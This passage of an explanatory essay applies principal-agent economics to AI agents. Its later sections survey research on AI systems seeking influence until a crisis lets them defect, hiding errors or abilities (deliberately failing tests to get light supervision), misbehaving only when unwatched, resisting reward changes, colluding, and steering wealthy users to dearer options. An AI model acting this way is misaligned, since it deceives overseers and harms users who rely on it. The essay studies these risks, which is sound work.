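Now suppose the company can have a reviewer check the bookkeeper's correspondence. The reviewer catches shirking with probability 0.6 and never accuses her wrongly. If she is caught, she forfeits her pay. A shirker now collects the bonus only if the money comes back anyway (probability 0.5) and the reviewer misses the shirking (probability 0.4), so her expected bonus from shirking is 0.2*b*. She works if 0.8*b* − 9 ≥ 0.2*b*, so a bonus of $15 is enough.

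| Arrangement | Promised pay | Expected pay | Bookkeeper's rent | Company keeps, before the cost of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sees her work | $9 fee | $9 | $0 | $71 |
| No pay, no review | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| Bonus only | $30 | $24 | $15 | $56 |
| Review and flat fee | $15 fee | $15 | $6 | $65 |
| Review and bonus | $15 bonus | $12 | $3 | $68 |

The review saves the company $12 compared with the bonus alone, so it is worth buying for less than $12. The review can't replace pay, because the threat of losing pay deters only someone who has pay to lose. A flat fee of $15 combined with the review would also get her to work, but it costs $3 more than the $15 bonus because she collects it even when the money doesn't come back. Principals mix rewards and monitoring because the cheapest contract uses both pieces of evidence about her work, the result and the review.

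The principal saves more by improving a poor review than by perfecting a good one. A review that caught shirking 20% of the time would cut expected pay from $24 to $18, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would save only a little over a dollar.

A review can benefit the company but leave the company and the bookkeeper worse off in total. If the review costs $10, the company gains $2 and the bookkeeper loses $12, although she would have done the same work without it for the larger bonus. A principal that counts only its own profit can therefore monitor too much. With the $70 overpayment, a $5 review does create value, because the bookkeeper does worthwhile work that she would otherwise have skipped. The company keeps $39 instead of $35.

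### The three parts of agency cost

Jensen and Meckling defined agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees (which they called "bonding"), and a residual loss. A bookkeeper's bonding might include buying insurance that compensates the company if she is negligent, which makes companies more willing to hire her. The residual loss is the monetary value of the harm to the principal when the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have wanted.

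When the company pays no bonus, the bookkeeper sends the letter and the residual loss is $21, the difference between $71 and $50. The rent is harder to classify. With a $30 bonus, the bookkeeper does exactly what the company wants, but the company is still $15 short of $71. Jensen and Meckling define "monitoring" broadly enough to include pay policies, so the rent fits best in that category. If the company combines the $15 bonus with a review, it is $8 short, of which $5 is the cost of the review and $3 is rent.

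A principal can manage an agent well and still bear a residual loss. Jensen and Meckling argued that a manager's failure to maximize the firm's value is "perfectly consistent with efficiency", because removing the remaining loss could cost more than the loss itself.

### Which signals belong in a contract

The example unrealistically assumes that the review never leads to a false accusation. Suppose instead that a bookkeeper who has worked is wrongly accused 10% of the time. She now needs a bonus of about $17.30 to make working worthwhile, and her expected pay rises from $12 to about $12.50. The review is still worth more than $11 to the company.

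Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved a general version of this. Any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, allows a contract that makes both sides better off. The exception is a signal that adds nothing to what the principal can already infer from the outcome. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give the exact condition. Let *x* be the outcome, *y* the extra signal and *a* the agent's action. The signal is useless if the joint density of *x* and *y* can take the form

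f(*x*, *y* | *a*) = g(*x*, *y*) × h(*x* | *a*).

The action *a* appears only in the factor that contains *x*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about *a* from *y*. For example, a colleague's hazy memory of how much the supplier repaid tells the company nothing new about the bookkeeper's effort, because it already has the bank statement. Her telephone records are useful because they show whether she chased the supplier. Information about events she can't influence can also be useful. If the supplier refused to repay anyone that month, her failure to recover the money is weaker evidence of shirking, and the contract should take that into account.

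Holmstrom also derived how pay should depend on the outcome. Write *s*(*x*) for the agent's pay, and G and U for how the principal and the agent value money. The best contract satisfies

G′(*x* − *s*(*x*)) / U′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ × f<sub>a</sub>(*x*, *a*) / f(*x*, *a*).

The left side compares the value of one more dollar to the principal and to the agent. If it were the same for every outcome, the two would be sharing risk ideally. The last fraction measures how much more likely the outcome becomes when the agent works a little harder. Because μ is positive, as Holmstrom proved, the agent should earn more than under ideal risk sharing after outcomes that effort makes more likely, and less after the others. Accident insurance has deductibles for the same reason, since drivers who must pay part of any damage have an incentive to drive carefully.

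This formula makes pay depend on the evidence because the agent would otherwise have no reason to work. Holmstrom pointed out that the principal is not quite judging the agent's diligence, though the formula makes it look that way. If the principal believes the model, they already know what a rational agent will do under the contract.

The agent in Holmstrom's model is risk-averse, meaning the agent prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the repairman gets a flat payment of 1/4 and the machine runs for an average of 1 unit of time. If the owner can't see it, and gives the same weight to the repairman's interests, the payment is 1/16 when the machine breaks down at once and grows the longer the machine runs. The repairman then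 bears the risk of bad luck and works less, and the average running time falls to 1/2.

Later theorists narrowed the result. Holmstrom's proof relies on the first-order approach, a shortcut that considers only small changes in the agent's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that an informative signal may have no value when this shortcut is invalid. For example, a signal that distinguishes a very diligent bookkeeper from a fairly diligent one doesn't help if the real temptation is to do nothing.

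### When the principal can measure only some of the work

The bookkeeper had a single task. In 1991 Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analyzed the case of an agent who has several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. They showed that if the tasks compete for the agent's time, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the others.

The manufacturer could make this mistake with its accounts clerk, who spends three minutes on each invoice. Suppose one of those minutes is spent checking the supplier's bank details, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the clerk checked them. To speed up the work, the manufacturer offers $0.50 per invoice on top of the clerk's wages. The clerk can handle 20 invoices an hour with the check and earn a $10 bonus, or skip it, handle 30 and earn $15.

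If the clerk stops checking, the month's 2,000 invoices take 33 fewer hours, which saves $1,333 at $40 an hour. After $1,000 in bonuses, the company appears to be $333 better off. But if two of the invoices carry forged bank details, each costing $5,000, and the check would have caught both, the company loses $10,000 by skipping it, far more than the $333 it saved.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder an agent's other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be, and that a flat salary can be best. This explains why many employers pay salaries even when they could count output. The principal can also split the work between agents, paying one clerk by the invoice to process payments and another a flat salary to check bank details.

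In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder tested a related problem by hiring students to identify euro coins. They monitored the quality of the work and penalized mistakes, but neither rewarded nor penalized punctuality. Quality improved only when the penalties were harsh, while punctuality became substantially worse under both mild and harsh penalties. Monitoring made no difference to theft, and 10% of the students stole. The fall in punctuality fits the multitask theory only loosely, because arriving on time doesn't obviously leave less time for sorting coins. The students may instead have been less punctual because they resented the checks.

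### When the agent's type is hidden

Watching the agent doesn't help a principal who needs to know the agent's ability before offering a contract. Suppose the company wants a bookkeeper to search a year's files for overpayments. A full search is worth $80 to the company, and a search of only the half with the largest invoices is worth $60. The full search costs a skilled bookkeeper $10, and the half search costs her $5. An unskilled bookkeeper takes much longer, so the costs are $30 and $15. Half the applicants are skilled, but the company can't tell which. It can see whether the search has been completed, so there is no hidden action.

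If the company offers $30 for the full search, every bookkeeper accepts and the company keeps $50. The skilled ones collect a rent of $20 because they can pass as unskilled. If it offers $10, only the skilled ones accept, and the company keeps $35 on average.

The company can do better by offering a choice: $20 for the full search or $15 for half. Unskilled bookkeepers choose half, since the full search would cost them more than it pays. Skilled bookkeepers would gain $10 from either, so they are willing to do the full search. The company now keeps $60 half the time and $45 the other half, an average of $52.50, and the skilled bookkeepers' rent falls to $10. However, unskilled bookkeepers leave half the files unsearched, although finishing them would be worth $20 and cost only $15. The company gives up this useful work to stop skilled applicants from posing as unskilled.

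A principal learns little from an applicant's claim to be skilled, since anyone can make it. References, tests and trial periods are better evidence because an unskilled person would find it harder to get good results. The terms of the offer also affect who applies. A flat fee with no checks appeals most to someone who intends to do little work.

### How fines and competition reduce the rent

The $15 rent in the first example depends heavily on the assumption that the company cannot fine the bookkeeper. If she instead receives $15 when the money comes back and pays the company $15 when it doesn't, the gap in her pay between success and failure is still $30, so she has the same reason to work. Her expected pay is now 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = $9, which is what the work costs her. The company keeps $71, the same as if it could see all her work, so the review is worth nothing.

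Harris and Raviv (1979) reached the same conclusion more generally, finding that monitoring brings no gain if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about average pay. This holds only if her contract can make her bear losses. Many people have no savings to pay a fine with, and a risk-averse bookkeeper would demand extra pay for accepting the risk of one. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when agents are poor or risk-averse.

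Competition reduces this rent less than one might expect. If a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of $20, the company should refuse. The work would cost the rival $9 but raise her expected bonus by only 0.3 × 20 = $6, so she would send the letter instead. Bidders who can pay for the contract up front can compete the rent away, but such a payment works like a fine. A more efficient rival also reduces the rent. If the work costs her only $6, a $20 bonus is enough and the rent falls to $10.

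Competition can more easily reduce rents from hidden skill. If two skilled bookkeepers bid for the full search, each can profitably undercut the other until the price reaches $10.

### Whether control reduces effort

So far the bookkeeper has shirked whenever shirking paid, but some people do the work because they said they would. Suppose conscientious bookkeepers do the full job for a flat $9, while the others take the $9 and send the letter. The company keeps $71 with a conscientious bookkeeper and $41 with one of the others. If more than half are conscientious, the flat fee leaves the company with more on average than the $56 it keeps with the bonus, even though some bookkeepers abuse its trust.

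Control may also make conscientious people less willing to work. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Each agent started with 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received twice that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum of 10 points or leave the agent free. A purely selfish agent would give 10 points under the minimum and none without it. On average, agents gave 23 points when free and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum.

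A minimum of 5 points lowered the average more, from about 25 to about 12, while a minimum of 20 made little difference. The minimum forced selfish agents to give more, but others who would have been generous gave less. A low minimum raised the selfish agents' contributions too little to make up for this. Most of the agents who reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

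Later experiments mostly found a weaker effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and records its outcome as mixed. Ziegelmeyer's team repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits. In 2020 Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer compared online and laboratory participants and found control significantly more effective online. Principals often chose the strictest level of control, which also earned them the most. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign of harm. Workers repaid generosity, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

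*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence from an ordinary workplace that control can backfire. Staff at a German bakery chain with 145 stores filled in checklists on everything from when the bread left the oven to whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked staff which checklists took the most time for the least benefit, and the firm removed two of these in a random half of its stores. Sales rose by 2.7% and far fewer store managers quit. Losses from food waste and theft did not rise, and undercover shoppers' scores did not fall. But unskilled workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because they had benefited from the structure.

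Friebel and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. A problem occurs with probability *p* and costs the firm *k*, and the checklist solves it with probability *m*. Filling in the checklist takes staff time worth *c*, and the resentment it causes costs a further *θ*. The firm gains by removing the checklist if *c* + *θ* is greater than *mpk*. Even a small *θ* can matter, as the bookkeeper's contract shows. A review costing $5 leaves the company $7 better off than the bonus alone, but that gain disappears if she resents the review and her chance of success when working falls from 0.8 to 0.73.

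The effect at the bakery chain varied widely between stores. Before the experiment, regional managers predicted that removing the checklists would help in about half the stores they oversaw. Sales rose by 5% in those stores and did not change in the others. The estimates for the whole chain are somewhat noisy, and Friebel and colleagues cite several field trials in which monitoring improved performance. In one, at a call-centre company, suspected bad calls fell when managers announced more monitoring, although some workers behaved well either way. The bakery result is therefore better evidence against checks that staff consider pointless than against monitoring in general. After the experiment, the chain abolished one of the two checklists in every store and brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate production.

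## Whether the economic theory fits AI agents

The economists' results apply to an AI agent only as far as the assumptions behind them hold. The economists assumed that the agent wants money, that the company knows what the agent might do, and that a court will enforce their contract. All of this was true of the bookkeeper. An AI agent has no use for money, might do something the company never thought of, and cannot be sued. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, began arguing in 2019 about how far the results apply.

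### The dispute over agency rents

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways people could gradually lose control of the future. Machine learning works best on goals that someone can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and less well on goals like actually preventing crime. Christiano expects the two kinds of goal to diverge as AI systems do more of the work. Police systems, for example, might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. He also worries that training could produce systems that seek influence. These would score well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence, so developers would struggle to tell them from systems that do as intended. They would make themselves useful until a crisis gave them more to gain by stopping. Christiano compared the early stages to principal-agent problems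 in human institutions.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He took Christiano to mean that agency rents and other agency losses would grow until AI left people worse off, and he knew of no research that supported this. Hanson expected that people who did twice as much through agents, and got twice the value, would lose about twice as much to agency problems and still be better off. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when outcomes are noisier or agents can coordinate more easily, but according to Hanson they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, who needs help running a kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with smarter advisers.

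Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that the research neither supports nor refutes Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them the scenario did not imply enormous rents. In it, ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and the harm would come later, if people came into conflict with them or kept too small a share of influence over the future. Agency theory covers only the rents. If the bookkeeper saved her $15 rents for years and then used the money to ruin the company, an economist would count only the rents as an agency cost.

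Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in a model's assumptions can completely change the best contract, so modest rents in one model are weak evidence about rents in a different situation. They searched the literature, consulted contract theorists and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. One commenter recommended their post but wished they had described the search, since much of their conclusion depends on relevant papers not existing.

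Hanson objected that they had overstated his view. He said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who say AI differs radically from the cases economists have studied. He added that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so anyone who thinks economists have neglected this has a "mild burden of proof" to build the missing models. Another comment called brittleness a complaint one could make about any theory.

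The exchange also led Carlier and Davidson to correct a claim about rents. They had first written that agents will inevitably earn some. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why agents competing for the work would not bid the rents away, and pointed to a model from a lecture in which monitoring is imperfect but the agent earns no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed the text to say that AI agents "could" earn them. The bookkeeper's contract shows why Dai was right to object. The company could never see her work, but she earned a rent only when the company also could not fine her.

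### Whether AI agents have stable preferences

The bookkeeper's preferences change little from week to week, so an economist can predict what she will do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers two readings of the claim that an AI agent has preferences too. On the literal reading, its preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. They may be hard to discover, because a model first learns to predict text and then goes through further training with complicated rewards. On the metaphorical reading, "preferences" is shorthand for behaviour consistent enough that an economist can describe it as if the agent were maximizing something, whatever happens inside the agent.

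The metaphorical reading is easier to test, because the test requires only a record of the agent's choices. An agent that chose supplier A over B, B over C and C over A would fail the test. Bergemann and colleagues cite one study in which GPT models often passed standard consistency tests, and another in which choices between pairs of options became more consistent as models grew larger. But they note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so they treat their own results as conditional on the agent's instructions.

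For the manufacturer, the relevant agent is the model together with its instructions. A clerk who receives a new manual is still the same agent, but an AI agent whose instructions have been rewritten may have different preferences from those the manufacturer observed in earlier tests.

### Whether reward moves them

Carlier and Davidson think the theory changes little if AI agents do not work for wages, because the wage could be some other resource they care about, such as computing power. Bergemann and colleagues identify a larger difference, which is that a reward in training is a number that a developer can raise without limit and at no cost. The trade-off between motivating an agent and paying it rents then disappears. If the bookkeeper's bonus had cost nothing, the company would have kept all of the $80 it expected to recover, instead of $56.

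Training rewards change which actions a model tends to take later. They are more useful to a developer than to a firm that deploys the finished model, because the firm usually cannot retrain it. The firm can still write instructions and set permissions. In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, forbidding an action amounts to giving it a reward of minus infinity, so permissions are a crude form of reward.

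Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like a response to incentives. If developers retrain every version of a model that they catch misbehaving, the surviving versions may be those that misbehave only when nobody is watching. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the model does not need to understand the situation for this to happen. A principal can still use the theory to predict the agent's conduct, but a good fit does not show that the agent is weighing up rewards.

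Free rewards do not solve the problem of measuring the right thing either. A bigger reward for the wrong thing makes matters worse.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions, to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts leave gaps, and so do reward functions. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to drive in circles hitting the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and trace them to causes that economists already know from studying contracts.

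| Why contracts have gaps | Parallel in reward design | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Unforeseen side effects | A supplier splits into two companies |
| Drafting takes effort | Engineering takes effort | The developer ignores rare currencies |
| A court could not verify the term | No known technique can teach it | "Treat suppliers fairly" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The company adds rules as problems appear |
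| One side conceals what it knows | The system conceals information to protect its current reward | The agent hides errors that would lead to retraining |

Unlike human agents, AI agents have goals chosen by their designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what people actually want. They call a system weakly strategic if it pursues its own reward at people's expense, and strongly strategic if it might also manipulate people or resist changes to that reward. To correct a strongly strategic system, a designer might have to compensate it for accepting the change, much as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms.

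Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that rewarding measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones, and this already applies to weakly strategic systems. Developers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without crashing, but rewarding it for helping traffic flow is difficult. They may therefore have to weaken the reward for speed to keep the car from neglecting cooperation.

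Human contracts work even when incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she could be charged for the damage or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult norms outside their rewards. They doubt that designers could build in a fixed set of values, because the right action depends on the situation. Breaking the vase may not matter, for example, if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

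*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and also treats complete contracts as infeasible, partly because human values are hard to translate into a reward. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they are more likely than the robot to infer that nobody wants a broken vase. But they have no wages or reputation to lose, and the threat of losing these helps enforce the unwritten terms of the worker's contract.

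### Whether the principal knows what the agent can do

Economists normally assume that the principal can list everything the agent might do. Suppose the company has overlooked that the bookkeeper can threaten the supplier with a smear campaign. The threat costs her nothing and always recovers the $100, but it ends a business relationship worth $500 to the company. With the $30 bonus, she earns $30 from the threat, compared with an average of $15 from either honest work or the standard letter. The company then loses $430 (100 − 30 − 500). If it had offered no bonus and let her send the letter, it would have gained $50 on average.

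The agent's rent in this example is only $30. A principal can therefore suffer a huge loss while the agent earns a modest rent, so evidence that rents are usually modest is not enough to establish how dangerous AI agents are. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, suggested that models of this kind are rare because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. It is difficult to know whether the principal has in fact overlooked something, and economists cannot find out from a contract model.

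The usual assumption is reasonable for an agent with few permissions. An agent that can only read invoices and pay known suppliers cannot start a smear campaign. The assumption is much less reasonable for an agent that can send emails or write and run code.

Bergemann and colleagues model a milder kind of ignorance, in which the principal knows neither the agent's aims nor its abilities. Together these make up the agent's "type". Abilities include both the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The two sides then interact in three steps:

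1. The agent reports a type. Its results on a test count as a report.
2. Under rules fixed in advance, the principal recommends what to do and sets rewards or permissions that depend on the report.
3. The agent learns more about the situation and acts, with or without following the recommendation.

Passing a test is strong evidence that an agent has the ability being tested, because an agent without it cannot pass. A failure is ambiguous because the agent may be hiding its ability. For example, an agent that can detect forged invoices can fail a forgery test on purpose.

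Let *H*(*t*) be what an agent of true type *t* expects if it reports honestly and follows the recommendation. Let *D*(*t*, *t*′) be the most it can expect if it poses as type *t*′ and then does whatever suits it. The principal's rules must satisfy

*H*(*t*) ≥ *D*(*t*, *t*′) for every type *t*′ that *t* can imitate.

This condition covers two deceptions used together. An agent could deliberately fail the forgery test, receive the light supervision that the company considers safe for a weak system, and then use the ability it had hidden. The rules don't need to deter a weak agent from posing as a strong one, because it can't. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the principal loses nothing by considering only rules under which the agent is honest and obedient, since these can reproduce the result of any more complicated scheme. The usefulness of testing depends partly on whether abler agents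 are also better aligned, because alignment matters when deciding how much discretion to grant.

The framework does not cover the smear campaign, because the principal must be able to list every action that some agent might take, even when unsure which of them this agent can take. The company could forbid everything it has not approved, but an approved action such as sending an email can still have uses that nobody foresaw.

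### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

In *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson's evidence came from economics, where strong institutions punish serious betrayal. Political history has plenty of worse cases. Edward V of England was a boy when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. One reader answered that adult rulers lose their thrones too, so these cases are evidence of the danger of clever advisers only if child rulers fare worse. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's main point that rents may be modest in the economists' models because someone can punish the agent.

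Carlier and Davidson accept that contracts would fail against AI systems too powerful for human institutions. They expect enforcement to work for systems about as clever as people, and argue that people would promptly stop using AI agents if enforcement failed. This last claim is doubtful because, as another reader pointed out, people might keep using an agent if its benefits outweighed the losses from its misconduct.

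With current AI agents, technical limits can replace much of the enforcement that courts provide for human contracts. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes what an agent can do from what the designer permits it to do. The designer can enforce these permissions by withholding tools, transactions or computing resources, and can promise wider access later in return for good conduct now. A payment limit at the bank protects the company better than court-awarded damages afterwards. AI agents may also make contracts cheaper to enforce in markets generally, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?* But technical limits protect the principal only if the agent cannot get around them, so the company has to trust the software that enforces them.

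### Whether the principal is as capable as the agent

Hanson was reassured that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as they could be. But in most of these models the principal is perfectly rational too, so, as a comment under Armstrong's post noted, the models can't represent differences in intelligence. They also exclude the outcome Hanson and Christiano were arguing about, because a principal who fully understands the odds will never accept a contract that leaves them worse off on average than having no agent.

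Takuro Yamashita, another economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said that economists could model a less rational principal but have seldom needed to for the questions they study. They have more often studied companies that exploit their customers' mistakes, treating the company as the principal.

A principal does not always need to be as capable as the agent to oversee it. The company can see that the $100 has come back without knowing how to argue with suppliers. It can also use one AI system to oversee another. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, a strong agent should choose a number equal to some true value, and people's loss is the square of the error. The strong agent prefers to overshoot by 0.3. A weaker monitor can detect this bias, but itself prefers an overshoot of 0.1. If the monitor can only approve the agent's choice or impose a fixed default, it approves, and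 people lose 0.3² = 0.09. If it can set the strong agent's rewards, it steers the agent to an overshoot of 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.1² = 0.01.

Letting the monitor set the rewards can also do harm. If the strong agent had no bias, people would lose 0.01 when the monitor set the rewards, but nothing under approval. Bergemann and colleagues design a menu of rewards that eliminates the loss in both cases, if the monitor's bias is within known limits. These results all require the monitor to see the strong agent's bias exactly, and a less capable overseer might well misjudge it.

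### When one AI agent supervises others

An AI agent can also be a principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervisor agent that divides a task among sub-agents and combines their answers. Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent has one sub-agent read scanned invoices and another verify bank details. Each sees material that the supervisor does not, and neither necessarily passes on its reasoning. The supervisor could ask for all of this, but it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and delegating would have little point if it had to review every step.

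Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that unequal information does no harm if the sub-agents share the supervisor's aims and report truthfully. Their evidence for a conflict of interest comes from experiments in which models schemed, meaning they covertly pursued their own aims. An agent that misbehaves unobserved is an example of hidden action, while one that feigns good conduct to win trust it can later abuse is an example of hidden information. Rauba and colleagues concede that this distinction is less clear than usual because an AI agent signs no contract, and they suggest treating deployment as the equivalent of signing.

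They also answer the objection that language models are not the rational actors of economic theory. They argue that developers train these models to optimize objectives, so the assumption of rationality fits the models better than it fits people. But much of their evidence of conflict comes from simulations, such as those where a model faces replacement. This evidence is little help in estimating how often a sub-agent that reads invoices will have an aim of its own. Where there is no conflict, the manufacturer needs better communication between its agents and doesn't need incentives.

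Having several agents can also help the principal. Bergemann and colleagues show that if agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, a designer can bring about any outcome by rewarding each agent for accurate reports on the others. This result depends on rewards being free and unlimited. It also shows only that good behaviour is one stable outcome, and does not show how to prevent the agents from colluding.

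### Personal agents that steer richer users to dearer options

Users often give personal AI agents access to their emails and financial records so that the agents can make better choices. The agent then knows the principal's private information, whereas economists usually worry about what the agent hides from the principal. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent uses the principal's information against the principal.

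The researchers invented 32 users by combining two levels of each of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All the users had the same name and made equivalent requests, for example one that mentioned a meeting in Chicago. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes. Prices never changed, so the agent could treat users differently only by recommending different options. In about 325,000 experiments with 13 models, the researchers compared the average price of the options recommended to wealthy users and to users in financial trouble.

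Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users in every domain with reliable data. The table shows the gap for five of the 13 models when the agent could look up the user's full profile.

| Model | Gap for flights | Gap for insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
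| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the gap came from steering wealthy users toward more expensive flights. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, wealthy users saw flights that cost $85 more on average, while poorer users saw flights that cost $51 less. This may be good service, since a rich traveller might want a better seat.

The models' recommendations are harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to that request with flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the most striking result comes from one model. The users were also invented, each test was a single exchange, and wealth had only two levels, which may exaggerate the effect.

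Nobody paid the agents to recommend expensive flights, so they earned no rent. The user who wanted the cheapest flight bears what Jensen and Meckling called a residual loss. Hanson had noted that a principal can get less of what they want even when the agent gains nothing. Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", but they don't assume that the agents have intentions. They suspect that the agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford, in which case the agents would be misreading the instruction rather than being disloyal in the usual sense.

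When the researchers blocked access to users' finances, the gap for flights fell to about $20 or less in the capable models. Blocking employment information left most of the gap in place and raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%. The agents could also infer wealth from emails, and seeing fewer emails sometimes widened the gap. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 after it had read two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Setting a maximum price worked better than asking for the cheapest option. When only the cheapest quarter of the options met the limit, the gap almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

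## How much discretion to grant an agent

Setting a maximum price for flights removes some of a personal agent's options without changing how it ranks the rest. Economists study limits of this kind in the theory of optimal delegation, where the principal cannot vary the agent's pay with its choices and decides only which actions to allow. This theory suits AI agents better than the theory of bonuses because it doesn't require the agent to want money, though the agent must still have stable preferences.

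### An informed agent with a known bias

Suppose the manufacturer needs between 0 and 100 tonnes of steel next month, and every amount is equally likely. Its AI agent has read the sales forecasts and knows the right amount, but the company does not. The agent prefers to order 10 tonnes too many, perhaps because its developer penalized shortages more heavily than waste. The company's loss is the square of the error, so an order 20 tonnes off costs four times as much as one 10 tonnes off.

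Let *θ* be the right order and *y* the actual order, both in hundreds of tonnes, and *b* the agent's bias, here 0.1. The company loses (*y* − *θ*)² and the agent loses (*y* − *θ* − *b*)². Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, call this model the workhorse of the field.

If the company decides alone, its best guess is 0.5 and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent decides freely, it orders *θ* + *b* every time and the company's loss is *b*² = 0.01.

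The company can do slightly better by capping the order. A cap of *c* affects only the cases in which the right order is above *c* − *b*, because in the others the agent wants less than the cap anyway. In the affected cases the agent orders exactly *c*, so *c* should equal the average right order among them, which lies halfway between *c* − *b* and 1:

*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1) / 2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

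Under this cap, the agent gets its way as long as the right order is below 1 − 2*b*, and each of those orders costs the company *b*². Above that point the order stays at 1 − *b*, and the error runs from *b* too much to *b* too little. The average loss is

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3,

or 0.0087 when *b* = 0.1.

| Agent's bias | Company decides alone | Agent decides freely | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
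|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Full delegation is better than deciding alone only while the bias is below about 0.29. Delegation with the best cap is better up to a bias of 0.5, where the agent orders 50 tonnes whatever the forecasts show, just as the company would have done by itself. A biased but informed agent is therefore often worth using, within limits. When the bias is small, the cap adds little to the gain from delegating.

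Holmstrom posed the general question in work published in 1977 and 1984, focusing on permitted ranges like this one. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that no more complicated set of permitted orders would beat the range in this example. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek give conditions under which a single range is best more generally, and find that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

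### When a simple cap is not enough

The cap works because the agent wants more steel when more is needed, but some agents want the same thing whatever the facts. A sales agent trained only to maximize orders would choose the cap every month, and the company would gain nothing from what the agent knows. Hu and Lei (2022) show in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* how the principal can do better with such an agent by keeping the right to reject its proposal in favour of an outside option.

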